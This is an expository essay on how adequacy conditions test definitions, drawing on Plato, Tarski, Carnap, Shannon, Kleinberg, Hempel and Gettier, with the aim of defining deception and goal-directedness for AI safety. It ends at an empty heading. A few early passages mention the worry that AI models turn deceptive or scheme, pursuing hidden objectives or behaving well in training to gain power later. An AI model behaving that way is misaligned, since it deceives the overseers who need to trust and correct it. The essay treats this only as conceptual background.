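# Adequacy Conditions for Definitions: Posing Problems Such as "Define Deception" or "Define Goal-Directedness"

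## What makes a definition adequate?

An adequacy condition is a requirement, stated before the search for a definition begins, that any acceptable definition of a term must meet. Philosophers and logicians use such conditions to pose problems whose solution is a definition. Suppose a supervisor asks a researcher to define deception, and the researcher answers, "To deceive someone is to cause them to believe something false." This definition covers a weather forecaster who misleads people through an honest mistake. Whether that makes it inadequate depends on what the supervisor wanted the definition for, which the supervisor didn't specify.

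AI safety researchers have practical reasons to want good definitions of deception and of goal-directedness (roughly, acting to bring about some outcome). In *Alignment is not solved*, Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, describes the worry that AI models will become agentic, learn to pursue goals their developers did not intend, and turn deceptive in the process. A precise definition could go into a training objective, an evaluation or a regulation. *Fundamentally Fuzzy Concepts Can't Have Crisp Definitions* lists these uses for the related concept of cooperation.

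### Reporting, stipulating, replacing

Some definitions, which philosophers call descriptive or lexical, report how people already use a word, so a mismatch with usage counts against them. The usual evidence of a mismatch is a counterexample, a case that the definition wrongly includes or excludes. Hansson (2006), in *How to define*, calls a definition too wide if it wrongly includes cases and too narrow if it wrongly excludes them. Hansson's example of a definition that is both is "a Scandinavian is a person who understands the Swedish language", which includes foreign students of Swedish and excludes Danes who never learned it.

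The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Definitions* (2008) distinguishes grades of adequacy. A definition is extensionally adequate if it has no actual counterexamples, meaning that it covers exactly the things to which the concept in fact applies. It is intensionally adequate if it has no possible counterexamples either. "George Washington is the first President of the United States" is only extensionally adequate, since someone else could have held the office first. "Water is H2O" is intensionally adequate, though it does not give the sense of the word "water", which people understood long before they knew any chemistry. The difference between extensional and intensional adequacy matters for defining deception, because a definition could fit every deception so far and fail on the first one that a new kind of system carries out.

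A stipulative definition assigns a meaning to a term and need not match earlier use. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) stipulates that an agent is scheming if it "covertly and strategically pursues a hidden objective". It notes that other common definitions reserve the word for agents that behave well in training in order to gain power later. None of these definitions is mistaken, since stipulations, in Hansson's terms, are fruitful or barren rather than correct or incorrect. He adds that the freedom to stipulate anything is a myth, because if an author defines "compound" to mean "atom", readers will not adopt the usage and probably will not keep track of it.

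Stipulations can also fail exact formal tests. Under the traditional account in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a definition must be conservative, meaning that it must not let anyone prove new claims in the old vocabulary. The new term must also be eliminable, meaning that every sentence containing it must have an equivalent sentence that does not. For example, "x is G if and only if x > 3 and x < 10" defines a made-up predicate G of numbers and passes both tests. Replacing the 3 with a stray variable gives "x is G if and only if x > y and x < 10". With y = 1 this definition implies that 5 is G, and with y = 7 it implies that 5 is not G. In classical logic every sentence follows from such a contradiction, so the definition is not conservative.

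Researchers often want an explication rather than a report of usage or a free stipulation. Explication is the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's term for replacing a vague concept with a more exact one that serves a stated purpose. The textbook example is the ordered pair in set theory, which must obey the law that ⟨x, y⟩ = ⟨u, v⟩ exactly when x = u and y = v. Defining ⟨x, y⟩ as the set {{x}, {x, y}} satisfies this law. It also makes x a member of a member of the pair, which is not part of the ordinary meaning of "pair". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy does not consider this an objection, because the definition preserves the function of the old notion. Defining the pair as {{y}, {x, y}} would also satisfy the law, so mathematicians can use either definition.

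Whether the forecaster refutes the definition depends on what the definition is for. If the researcher meant to report English usage, the forecaster is a counterexample, since speakers do not call honest mistakes deception. If the researcher was stipulating a meaning, the forecaster is only an odd case that deserves a footnote. If the researcher was offering an explication, the answer depends on its purpose, and an engineer who wants to reduce users' false beliefs from any source might be glad to include the forecaster. Someone who poses a definition problem without saying what the definition is for has therefore not yet said what would count as failure. Philosophers are not always careful about this. Hansson points to the large literature on "knowledge", where it is often unclear whether an author is describing ordinary language, recommending a useful concept or stating the essence of knowing.

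### Propose, refute, repair

Plato's *Meno* (trans. W. R. M. Lamb, *Plato in Twelve Volumes, Vol. 2*, 1924) shows the classical method for testing a definition. Socrates asks Meno what virtue is. Meno answers that a man's virtue is to manage the city, a woman's is to order the house, and children, old men and slaves have others. Socrates complains that he asked for one virtue and got a swarm. He wants the common character that makes them all virtues. In modern terms, his requirement is a desideratum, an adequacy condition stated as a general property of the definition.

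Meno next defines virtue as "the power of governing mankind". Socrates replies with a test case, which is a described situation paired with the verdict a good definition should yield. A slave can have virtue, but a slave who governed his master would hardly be a slave, so the definition is too narrow. It is also too wide because it includes governing unjustly, which is not virtue. Socrates suggests adding "justly".

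Meno's third attempt defines virtue as the desire for honourable things together with the ability to get them. Socrates argues that everybody desires the good, so only the ability is left to distinguish virtuous people from others. Meno counts gold and silver among the goods, but he concedes that getting them unjustly is vice. The obvious repair is again to add "justly", yet the two have already agreed that justice is a part of virtue. In the translation at the Logos Library, Socrates concludes that Meno has explained virtue by means of a piece of virtue, and that they must ask the original question again.

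Unlike the earlier definitions, the repaired one gets the test cases right, but it breaks another condition, that a definition should use only terms its audience already understands. Socrates had illustrated this a little earlier with figure, or shape. He first defined figure as what always follows colour, and Meno objected that this would not help a person who did not know what colour was. Socrates then offered "limit of solid", which used geometrical terms that Meno had just said he understood. Without a restriction like this, test cases do little to rule out bad definitions, since "An act is deceptive if the agent performs it deceptively" agrees with any list of cases.

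By now Meno is exasperated, and he asks how one can search for a thing one does not know, "how will you ever know that this is the thing"? Socrates answers that the soul knew everything before birth and can recollect it. Even without this doctrine, the dialogue supports the observation that Meno can sort cases of virtue without much trouble, although he cannot say what virtue is. The method depends on this ability, since the people who judge the cases are the same people who lack the definition.

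Shaffer (2015), in *The Problem of Necessary and Sufficient Conditions and Conceptual Analysis*, describes the modern version of the procedure. The philosopher proposes necessary and sufficient conditions, then tests them on real or imagined cases, using intuition to judge whether the concept applies. (Edmund Gettier's 1963 cases against defining knowledge as justified true belief are the most famous use of it.) Shaffer objects that nobody has a sound account of "necessary and sufficient". If "p is sufficient for q" means only the "if p then q" of elementary logic, then of any two statements at least one is sufficient for the other, so Earth's being a planet would be sufficient for electrons' having a negative charge. This is a problem for the textbook account of sufficiency, but it does little damage to definitions. A definition claims that everything that meets the conditions falls under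 the concept, and the reverse, and logic does not guarantee that one of any two properties is sufficient for the other in this sense. For example, neither being red nor being round is sufficient for the other, since some red things are not round and some round things are not red.

Hansson gives a version of the procedure for everyday work. The definer lists cases the definition should cover and cases it should not, including plenty near the border, and adjusts the definition until it fits both lists. His example is "traffic accident", which he first defines as "an event in which a motor vehicle causes personal injury". A collision between two cyclists that damages a bicycle should count, so the vehicle needs no motor and material damage is enough. A jogger breaking her arm on a parked car should not count, so the vehicle must be moving. A man deliberately running over his ex-wife should not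 count either, so the harm must be unintentional. The result is "an event in which a moving vehicle causes unintentional personal injury or material damage".

That definition fits his eight cases. It also seems to cover a farmer who backs a tractor into his own fence in the middle of a field, and neither list settles whether it should. Hansson says that a full discussion would need longer lists. He also warns that the recipe works best for definitions that report usage. With stipulations it tends to produce a tangle of exception clauses, so he prefers instead to repair the worst defect of a draft, check how much complexity the repair adds, and stop when further repairs are not worth the added complexity. When he works on "discrimination" in this way, he asks whether unfair treatment of a single person, unconnected with any group, should count, and he leaves that decision to the definer.

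### Tarski's condition for truth

The logician Alfred Tarski gave the cleanest example of a condition that stands apart from the definition it tests. He worked it out in a Polish monograph of 1933, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Semantic Theory of Truth* recounts, and explained it for a wider public eleven years later. Tarski (1944), in *The Semantic Conception of Truth and the Foundations of Semantics*, wanted a definition of "true sentence" that would capture the old Aristotelian idea that a true statement says of what is that it is. Before offering one he asked what any such definition would have to achieve. Whatever else it does, it must imply this:

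The sentence "snow is white" is true if, and only if, snow is white.

Tarski called a definition of truth materially adequate if it implies every equivalence of the form "X is true if, and only if, p", where p is any sentence of the language in question and X is a name for that sentence. He called this criterion Convention T, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tarski's Truth Definitions*.

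Tarski stressed that the pattern is not itself a definition. Each instance explains what the truth of one sentence consists in, but a language can contain infinitely many sentences, in which case no one could list every instance. His actual definition uses satisfaction, the relation that snow bears to the expression "x is white". He specified which objects satisfy the simplest expressions, then how satisfaction of a compound depends on satisfaction of its parts. A complete sentence has no free variables, so either all objects satisfy it or none do. The true sentences are those that all objects satisfy. Convention T doesn't include any of these steps, so a person could accept the condition without knowing how to meet it.

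Yet any two definitions that meet the condition have the same extension. Both make "snow is white" true if and only if snow is white, so they agree about that sentence, and the same argument works for every other sentence of the language. The condition can also show that a problem has no solution. If a language has a truth predicate for its own sentences, one can form a sentence in it that means "this sentence is not true," and the condition then requires that sentence to be true if and only if it is not true. Tarski concluded that one must define truth for a language in a second, richer language.

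Much of this success comes from a peculiarity of truth. Copying a sentence is enough to give the right verdict on it, so a single line covers every possible case. No comparable pattern is known for deception, where someone has to judge the cases. Tarski also claimed exact results only for languages with an exactly specified structure; for English, the method can at best approximate. He did not argue that his was the "right" conception of truth, a phrase he said he did not understand. He said he would not feel hurt if a world congress voted to give the word "true" to another conception and call his "frue".

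### Carnap's four requirements

Convention T presupposes that people already agree, sentence by sentence, on what the definition should imply. Carnap dealt with concepts that lack such agreement through explication, the task of "transforming a given more or less inexact concept into an exact one", as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap* notes that he gave his fullest account of it in the opening chapter of *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950). Carnap called the old concept the explicandum and its replacement the explicatum, and he set four requirements for the explicatum. It should be similar enough to the old concept to replace it in most of its uses. Exact rules should govern its use. It should be fruitful, by which Carnap meant that it supports many general statements, such as empirical laws or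 logical theorems. It should also be as simple as the other three requirements allow.

Carnap's example was fish. People once classed whales and seals as fish because they live in the water. Zoologists replaced this concept with a narrower one, which Carnap called *piscis*, that covers roughly the cold-blooded aquatic vertebrates with gills throughout life. These animals have far more other properties in common than water-dwellers in general do, so zoologists can state more laws about them. Gustafsson (2007) concludes that considerable differences between the old concept and the new are required, not just permitted, since there would be no point in replacing a defective concept with one just like it.

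So the whale is a counterexample to *piscis* as a report of how people once used "fish", but not as an explication. The example illustrates fruitfulness better than exactness, because the old fishermen had little doubt about whales and zoologists overruled them. Anyone who defines deception for use in safety work may also want to overrule some ordinary judgments, and Carnap's requirements allow this but don't specify how many. All four requirements come in degrees, and Carnap didn't say how to weigh them against each other when, for example, a more fruitful definition is less similar to ordinary usage. Two competent judges can therefore accept all four and still rank two definitions of deception in opposite orders.

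### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

Bowkis and colleagues, following an earlier essay by Leike, distinguish crisp tasks from fuzzy ones. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem, is one whose success can be verified and on whose correct answers experts reliably agree. A fuzzy task lacks clear evaluation criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about the result. Choosing Convention T was not a crisp task, but once Tarski had fixed it and the languages involved, defining truth was, as he put it, a purely deductive problem, and therefore crisp. "Define deception", with nothing added, is fuzzy throughout, and Joe Carlsmith says in *Can we safely automate alignment research* that the available check on such conceptual work, "humans think about it", is comparatively weak.

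Some fuzzy tasks are harder to judge than others. Bowkis and colleagues point out that people can tell whether a photograph contains a bus even if they cannot say exactly how. On other fuzzy tasks, human judgement goes wrong systematically, which makes AI research hard to supervise. People can probably recognize many single cases of deception as they recognize the bus, but a general definition of deception is probably harder to judge. This is the best argument for test cases, which let a judge replace one hard verdict on the whole definition with several easier ones, though someone must still choose the cases.

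Some concepts may also have no exact definition that fits them. *Fundamentally Fuzzy Concepts Can't Have Crisp Definitions* suggests, with stated low confidence, that cooperation and human values are such concepts, and that a mathematical definition that works in one setting will probably fail in others. If deception is also such a concept, no single definition will work for all purposes. An evaluator could still look for a definition that works in a particular kind of test, which is all Carnap required of an explication.

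## What can a list of desiderata settle on its own?

Convention T fixes the extension of "true" because it has an instance for every sentence of the language. Most lists of desiderata are looser. They name a few general properties that a good definition should have, and someone then has to work out which definitions have them. Sometimes exactly one definition does, sometimes none does, and sometimes the list is so strong that only a useless definition meets it. For philosophical concepts, many definitions usually meet the list, so it gives no reason to prefer one of them over another.

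### Shannon's measure of uncertainty

In 1948 the mathematician Claude Shannon wanted a number H that measures how uncertain someone is about which of several events will happen, when they know only the probabilities p₁, …, pₙ. In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* he required three things of it. H should vary continuously with the probabilities. If all n events are equally likely, H should grow as n grows. And if someone breaks a choice into successive steps, H for the whole choice should equal the sum of the steps' H values, each weighted by the probability of reaching that step.

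Suppose a bag holds three red balls, two blue ones and a green one, and somebody draws a ball. You could learn its colour all at once. Or you could first learn whether it is red and then, if it isn't, whether it is blue or green. The second question comes up only half the time, and its answers have probabilities 2/3 and 1/3. So the requirement about steps implies that

H(1/2, 1/3, 1/6) = H(1/2, 1/2) + ½ H(2/3, 1/3).

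Shannon used these same numbers to illustrate it. He then proved that the only functions meeting all three requirements have the form

H = −K (p₁ log p₁ + … + pₙ log pₙ),

where K is a positive constant that amounts to a choice of unit. He called this quantity entropy.

The proof starts by letting A(n) be the uncertainty among n equally likely events. A choice among eight is the same as three successive choices between two, so A(8) = 3A(2), and in general A(sᵐ) = mA(s). Logarithms have this property, and Shannon had to show that no other function meets his conditions. For any whole numbers s and t above 1, and any n, however large, some m satisfies sᵐ ≤ tⁿ < sᵐ⁺¹. Because A grows with the number of events, mA(s) ≤ nA(t) ≤ (m+1)A(s), so A(t)/A(s) lies between m/n and (m+1)/n. The ratio log t/log s lies between the same bounds, which are only 1/n apart. Since n can be as large as we like, the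 two ratios must be equal, and A(t) = K log t for some constant K.

The bag shows how to get from there to unequal probabilities. It holds six equally likely balls, so the uncertainty about which ball came out is log 6, taking K = 1. One can also learn the colour first and then which ball of that colour it was, which gives

log 6 = H(1/2, 1/3, 1/6) + ½ log 3 + ⅓ log 2 + ⅙ log 1.

With logarithms to base 2, this is 2.585 = H + 0.792 + 0.333 + 0, so H is about 1.459 bits. Using the two questions instead gives 1 + ½ × 0.918, which is also 1.459. The same method works for any rational probabilities, and continuity extends the result to irrational ones.

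The theorem depends mostly on the requirement about steps. Without it, many other measures would qualify, such as the probability that two independent draws, with the first ball put back, give different colours. That measure is continuous and grows with the number of equally likely events, but for the bag it gives 11/18 if one learns the colour all at once and 13/18 if one adds up the two questions. Someone who prefers this measure need only deny that uncertainty should add up across steps in Shannon's way, and the theorem gives them no reason to change their mind. Still, one can find the requirement plausible without having thought of a logarithm, so the theorem does show something that isn't obvious from its premises.

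Shannon wrote that his uniqueness theorem was "in no way necessary for the present theory" and that the real justification of his definition lay in its implications. One implication is that if a source emits N symbols with entropy H bits per symbol, then for large N we can for most purposes act as if there were only 2ᴴᴺ possible messages, all equally likely. An engineer can therefore use H to work out how many bits a good code needs. This is what Carnap meant by fruitfulness, and it would count in favour of the formula even if nobody had proved it unique.

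The uniqueness result also holds only for finite lists of probabilities, the case for which Shannon stated his requirements. He extended the formula to continuous quantities by analogy, and the resulting entropy can be negative and depends on the coordinates. A position spread evenly over half a metre has an entropy of −1 bit when measured in metres and about 5.6 bits when measured in centimetres.

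### Kleinberg's three conditions on clustering

Clustering means sorting items into groups so that similar items are together, based on a number for how dissimilar each pair is. There is no agreed definition of a cluster. In 2002 the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg proposed three conditions on any method that takes a table of these dissimilarities and returns a grouping. Kuroda, Dreveton and colleagues (2026) describe them in *Hierarchical Clustering Can Jointly Satisfy Richness, Consistency, and Scale Invariance*. Scale invariance means that multiplying every entry in the table by the same positive number leaves the grouping unchanged. Richness means that every possible grouping is the output for some table. Consistency means that if we make items within each returned group more similar and items in different groups less similar, the method still returns the same grouping.

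Kleinberg proved that no method meets all three. Richness implies that some table makes the method put every item into a single group. Since no two items are then in different groups, consistency implies that lowering any entries of that table still gives a single group. We can multiply any other table by a positive number small enough that each entry drops below the corresponding entry of the first table. The method must then return a single group for the shrunken table and, by scale invariance, for the table before it was shrunk. The method therefore returns a single group for every input, which contradicts richness.

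Suppose, for example, that every two of four songs have a dissimilarity of 10 and that the method puts all four into one group. Now suppose the dissimilarity of songs A and B drops to 1, as does that of C and D, while the other entries stay the same. Consistency still requires one group, although most people would now see two. In *Clustering Redemption*, Cohen-Addad, Kanade and Mallmann-Trenn (2018) blame the consistency condition because moving the members of a cluster closer together can also split it.

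Relaxing richness doesn't help much, because the argument only needs two groupings to be attainable, the one that puts everything in a single group and any other. *Possibility results for graph clustering* (2018) contains a version of the theorem for networks. In that version a method only has to be able to return connected groups, and the impossibility still holds.

Cohen-Addad and colleagues instead apply consistency only when the natural number of clusters stays the same. They give each grouping a score, where lower is better, and define the natural number as the k at which going from k − 1 to k groups cuts the lowest possible score by the largest factor. In single linkage, the score is the total length of the links needed to hold each group together. For the four songs after the change, that score is 12 with one group, 2 with two and 1 with three. Going from one group to two cuts it by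 a factor of six, and going from two to three cuts it by a factor of only two, so the natural number is two. Single linkage meets the revised conditions, provided one excludes the two extreme groupings (everything together and everything apart). The k-means method, which minimises squared distances to the centres of the groups, does not meet them in general, though it does on data whose clusters are far apart and of similar size.

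An earlier reply by Ben-David and Ackerman applied the conditions to the scores given to groupings instead of to the methods that produce them. As Cohen-Addad and colleagues describe it, tightening a grouping must not make its score worse, but another grouping may then score better, so the best grouping can change.

Kuroda and colleagues change the output to a hierarchy, in which clusters are nested inside larger clusters. All four songs can then form one cluster that contains the clusters {A, B} and {C, D}. Consistency now requires only that the old clusters survive, and new ones may appear inside them. They also adapt the other two conditions and add one, that the labels of the items must not matter. The original list had no solutions, but the new list has uncountably many (more than one could number 1, 2, 3 and so on).

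Kleinberg's theorem proves that the conditions on the list conflict, though each looks harmless alone. The proof doesn't show which one to give up. Researchers mostly gave up consistency because of examples like the four songs, so they used their judgment about a test case to decide which desideratum to drop.

### Hempel's conditions on confirmation

Philosophers say that an observation confirms a hypothesis when it supports the hypothesis, even if it doesn't prove it. *Studies in the Logic of Confirmation (II.)* (Hempel 1945) lists conditions of adequacy for any definition of confirmation. Under the entailment condition, an observation report confirms whatever it logically entails, so "a is black" confirms "a is black or grey". Under the special consequence condition, a report that confirms a hypothesis also confirms everything the hypothesis entails.

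He also considered the converse consequence condition, by which a report that confirms a hypothesis confirms every stronger hypothesis that entails it. This has some appeal. Physicists do regard the observations that confirm Kepler's laws of planetary motion as support for Newton's law of gravitation, from which (with some further assumptions) Kepler's laws follow. But put the three conditions together, and let E and H be any two statements at all:

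1. E entails E, so by the entailment condition E confirms E.
2. "E and H" entails E, so by the converse consequence condition E confirms "E and H".
3. "E and H" entails H, so by the special consequence condition E confirms H.

In Hempel's own example, E is "a is a raven" and H is Hooke's law, which relates the stretch of a spring to the force on it. E confirms Hooke's law, and since H could be any statement, E also confirms the denial of Hooke's law. A definition can therefore meet all three conditions only by making every statement confirm every other.

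Hempel dropped the converse consequence condition. He explained the case of Kepler and Newton by a special tie between the laws, since the weaker is essentially an instance of the stronger. No such tie connects ravens with springs. Later work shows that he had little choice. Huber (2007), in *Hempel's Logic of Confirmation*, points out that any statement E confirms any hypothesis H even without the special consequence condition. E entails "E or H", so E confirms "E or H" by the entailment condition. H also entails "E or H", so E confirms H by the converse consequence condition. Le Morvan (1999), in *The Converse Consequence Condition and Hempelian Qualitative Confirmation*, had already derived the result from these two conditions, and Moretti (2003), in *Why the Converse Consequence Condition cannot be accepted*, argues that it is decisive against the converse consequence condition. The only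 alternative would be to give up the entailment condition and hold that a report can guarantee a hypothesis without supporting it, which is hard to believe.

Carnap's objection went further. He thought that Hempel had run together two different relations. In one of them, E confirms H if E raises the probability of H. In the other, E confirms H if the probability of H given E exceeds some fixed value, say one half. The special consequence condition holds for the second relation, because whatever H entails is at least as probable as H. It fails for the first, and Carnap had a chess tournament to show it, which John Earman and Wesley Salmon repeat in *The Confirmation of Scientific Hypotheses*. Ten players have equal chances of winning:

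| | Locals | Out-of-towners |
|---|---|---|
| Juniors | 1 man, 2 women | 2 men |
| Seniors | 2 men | 3 women |

Learning that a woman won raises the probability that an out-of-towner won from 1/2 to 3/5. "An out-of-towner won" implies that the winner was an out-of-towner or a senior, yet the probability of this second claim falls from 7/10 to 3/5, because it leaves out only the three local juniors, and two of them are women.

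High probability doesn't quite fit what Hempel meant by confirmation either. He wanted a single black raven to confirm that all ravens are black, and Earman and Salmon note that one raven will hardly ever raise the probability of that hypothesis above one half. Huber reads Hempel more charitably than Carnap did. A good hypothesis should be both plausible and informative, but stronger hypotheses are more informative and less plausible. On Huber's reading, Hempel wanted confirmation to capture both virtues, saw from the triviality result that no single relation could, and kept plausibility. The special consequence condition still has its appeal. Gemes, in *Carnap-Confirmation, Content-Cutting, & Real Confirmation*, calls the idea that confirmation passes to consequences intuitive, and Carnap's notion notorious for violating it.

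Hempel wrote that his examples suggested the entailment condition but did not prove it, and that adopting it as a standard was a stipulation. A definition that meets his conditions therefore agrees with his decisions about confirmation, and someone who doubts those decisions learns little from the agreement. Philosophers learned more from the triviality result, which gave them a reason to separate two relations that the word "confirm" had covered.

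### When many definitions survive

Without converse consequence, Hempel's list is too weak to rule out an inadequate definition. The remaining conditions are the entailment condition, a consequence condition slightly stronger than the special one, and a consistency condition, by which a consistent report never confirms hypotheses that contradict it or one another. Hempel noticed that entailment itself meets all three. One could therefore define "B confirms H" as "B entails H" and satisfy the list, but then observing black ravens would not confirm that all ravens are black if there may be more ravens to come, since no number of black ravens would entail it.

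Hempel's own proposal, the satisfaction criterion, passes too. Its basic idea is that a report confirms a hypothesis if it entails what the hypothesis would assert in a world containing only the objects in the report. Suppose the report describes a black raven, a black object that is not a raven, and an object that is neither. In a world of just these three things all ravens are black, so the report confirms "all ravens are black". Under plain entailment it does not, because there may be other ravens. The two definitions therefore disagree about a very ordinary kind of confirmation, and the list cannot decide between them. To exclude plain entailment, Hempel had to add that a definition must come reasonably close to the concept that scientists use. He did not expect full agreement on what comes close. If two definitions both did, he would choose between them largely by their logical properties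 and by how simple and comprehensive the resulting theories are.

Kuroda and colleagues examined how much the clustering methods that satisfy their list of conditions can differ. Some of these methods refine others, meaning that they return the same clusters and more, but no method refines all the rest, and uncountably many of the most detailed ones are incompatible with each other. The conditions do rule out average linkage and several other standard methods, even in versions that can merge more than two groups at a time. Every method that satisfies the conditions also returns all clusters that are sufficiently well separated from the other items, though how much separation is sufficient depends on the method. Any finite number of these methods therefore have a core set of clusters in common. When the researchers added the condition that a method must exactly recover a hierarchy already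 encoded in the dissimilarities, uncountably many methods still passed.

The backbone suggests a sensible way to use a list that many definitions meet. If all those definitions agree on a case, the case is settled, given the list, and the rest are open. Some cases are settled only because a condition states the verdict outright. The definitions that meet Hempel's conditions all agree that "a is black" confirms "a is black or grey", but that is just the entailment condition applied to an example. By contrast, no condition on the clustering list mentions well-separated clusters, and it took a proof to show that they appear in every output. Agreement of this second kind is more useful to someone who wonders whether the conditions already contain the answer.

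Many definitions of a philosophical concept usually satisfy all its desiderata, because the desiderata seldom constrain numerical values as tightly as Shannon's requirement about steps does. For example, a measure of goal-directedness should presumably give zero to a system whose actions affect nothing, but countless measures do that. This can be harmless. If an engineer needs a clustering method and cares only about well-separated clusters, any of the admissible methods might do. But if the engineer's purpose depends on a case the desiderata leave unsettled, the engineer needs another condition or a verdict on that case.

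### Elgin's puzzle about definition

One can also draw up a list of conditions for definition itself. Elgin (2022), in *Definition*, does this for real definitions, which state what it is to be a certain thing, such as a triangle or a just act, and do not merely report how people use a word. He finds that five plausible principles are inconsistent:

- Coextensionality: if to be F is, by definition, to be G, then exactly the same things are F and G.
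- Irreflexivity: nothing is, by definition, itself. "Justice is justice" does not define justice.
- Case congruence: definitions carry over to their cases. If "male sibling" defines what a brother is, then "John is a male sibling" defines what it is for John to be a brother.
- Expansion: within the content of a definition, one may replace a term with its own definition.
- Definability: definition has a definition.

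The argument can start from any correct definition, such as that to be a triangle is, by definition, to be a three-angled polygon. By definability, some relation D defines definition. By case congruence, for triangle to have three-angled polygon as its definition is, by definition, for D to hold between triangle and three-angled polygon. Expansion lets us replace "triangle" with "three-angled polygon" in that last clause, which gives the claim that D holds between three-angled polygon and itself. By coextensionality, this claim is true exactly when the original definition is correct, so it is true. D and definition are also coextensive, so to be a three-angled polygon is, by definition, to be a three-angled polygon, which irreflexivity forbids.

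Elgin takes no stand on which principle to give up, but he reviews the drawbacks of the options. He knows of no independent reason to reject coextensionality, and philosophers rely on it whenever they reject a definition because of a counterexample. Those who think that a definition is simply an identity can give up irreflexivity, since everything is identical to itself. Case congruence fails if only simple terms have definitions and whole propositions, such as the proposition that John is a brother, do not. Elgin derives expansion from three other principles, so anyone who gives it up must also give up at least one of those. Someone who gives up definability treats definition as a primitive notion, and then cannot appeal to a definition of definition to explain why, say, moral rightness has the definition it has.

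For anyone trying to define deception, definability seems the easiest of the five desiderata to give up. Testing a definition by counterexamples depends on coextensionality, and rejecting circular definitions like Meno's depends on something close to irreflexivity, but neither practice requires a definition of "definition".

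## How much does a verdict on one case prove?

A counterexample works only if we trust somebody's verdict about the case. The most famous verdict in philosophy concerns a man with ten coins in his pocket. Gettier (1963), in *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?*, a paper of under three pages, attacked the definition on which a person S knows that P if and only if

- P is true,
- S believes that P, and
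- S is justified in believing that P.

Roderick Chisholm and A. J. Ayer had recently defended versions of it in slightly different words.

### The ten coins

Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The company president has assured Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith infers that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact Smith will get the job, and he too has ten coins in his pocket, but he doesn't know either fact. His conclusion is true, he believes it, and he has good evidence for it. Yet Gettier thought it clear that Smith doesn't know it, because it is made true partly by the coins in his own pocket, which he has never counted.

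In Gettier's second case, Smith has strong evidence that Jones owns a Ford. Smith picks a city at random and infers that either Jones owns a Ford or their friend Brown is in Barcelona. Jones turns out to be driving a rented car, but Brown happens to be in Barcelona.

Gettier stated two assumptions. The first is that a person can be justified in believing something false, as Smith is in believing that Jones will get the job. The second is that if someone is justified in believing one thing and deduces another from it, they are justified in believing the second thing too. A defender of the definition could deny either assumption, but either denial creates a problem. If only true beliefs could be justified, the requirement that P be true would be redundant. If the second assumption were false, Smith could have excellent reason to believe that Jones will get the job and has ten coins, correctly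 deduce something from this, and still have no good reason to believe what he deduced.

The two cases refute only half of the definition, the claim that the three conditions are sufficient for knowledge. Knowledge may still require truth, belief and justification, so it was natural to look for a fourth condition.

### No false premises, and the fake barns

In both cases Smith reasons from a falsehood. Michael Clark suggested, also in 1963, that knowledge must not rest on false grounds. If we add this condition to the definition, Smith's beliefs no longer count as knowledge, but ordinary beliefs inferred from good premises still do.

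A later case has no obvious false premise. Henry is driving through the country when he sees a barn and believes that it is a barn. Unknown to him, the district is full of fake barns, façades that look like barns from the road, and he happens to be looking at the only real one. Alvin Goldman published the case in 1976 and credited it to Carl Ginet. Many epistemologists judged that Henry doesn't know he is looking at a barn, since he would have believed the same thing in front of any of the fakes. But he formed his belief by looking and did not infer it from anything false, so the repaired definition implies that he knows.

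A defender of the repair could answer that Henry tacitly assumes that whatever looks like a barn around there is a barn. This is false, so the repair would exclude him after all. But people tacitly assume a great deal, and they would know very little if every false assumption destroyed knowledge. A teacher who miscounts 30 pupils as 31 and concludes that they will all fit into a 50-seat coach seems to know that they will fit. (Ted Warfield published a very similar case in 2005.) The defender therefore has to specify which false assumptions matter. "The ones that prevent knowledge" would fit every case but would be circular, like Meno's last definition of virtue.

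The defender could also accept that Henry knows. Accepting that Smith knows in the coin case would be logically the same reply, but it sounds much less plausible.

### When a theory may overrule a verdict

A real counterexample refutes a universal claim, but philosophers have only a judgement that something is a counterexample. Moti Mizrahi argues that such a judgement therefore supports only the conclusion that either the theory is false or some auxiliary assumption is, in particular the assumption that intuitive judgements about hypothetical cases are a good way of finding out the truth. This is correct, but it doesn't help anyone decide which to give up. Mizrahi's point also applies to thermometer readings, which people rightly trust most of the time.

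Weatherson (2003), in *What Good are Counterexamples?*, goes further and argues that knowledge might be justified true belief in spite of Gettier. He accepts that Smith seems not to know, but many things that seem true are false. In experiments by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, for example, people judged a conjunction to be more probable than one of its own parts. Moral philosophers already allow for this possibility. When utilitarianism implies that one should punish an innocent person, they count it against the theory, but few consider the theory refuted. Epistemologists, by contrast, have dropped dozens of accounts of knowledge, each because of a single case, and Weatherson thinks the epistemologists are usually the ones making the mistake.

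Weatherson judges a philosophical theory by four tests. It should agree with most of our intuitions about cases, especially the strong ones; have no unacceptable theoretical consequences; pick out something theoretically important and explain it in terms that are themselves important; and be simple. Intuitions about cases still matter, since the theory that someone knows that p whenever they exist and p is true is very simple but absurd. But the theory that knowledge is justified true belief gets most ordinary cases right, and Weatherson thinks it does better than its rivals on the other three tests.

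His best example of a theory that justifies rejecting an intuition concerns the word "voluntary". Gilbert Ryle thought that a morally neutral act, such as scratching one's head, was neither voluntary nor involuntary. Paul Grice replied that calling such an act voluntary can be true but sounds odd, because people raise the matter only when something about the act is suspect. Grice's account is simpler than Ryle's and explains why Ryle's seemed right.

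An obvious objection is that someone who says that Smith knows has merely changed the meaning of "know". Weatherson answers with a theory of meaning from David Lewis. A word means whatever property best balances fitting our use of the word and being natural (roughly, simple and theoretically important). People who used to say that whales are fish were wrong, even though they used the word "fish" as everyone around them did. If no natural property fits our use of "know" very closely, the best candidate could be one that applies to Smith, even though we judge that he doesn't know. Weatherson takes the long failure to find a better definition as a sign that no natural property fits more closely.

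The weak point of this argument is its assumption that justified true belief is a natural property. Weatherson himself says it is possible, "although perhaps not likely", that the old definition is true. His argument is convincing when a theory is good on other grounds and someone can explain the mistaken verdict, as Grice did, but we lack such an explanation for Gettier's cases.

### Overfitting

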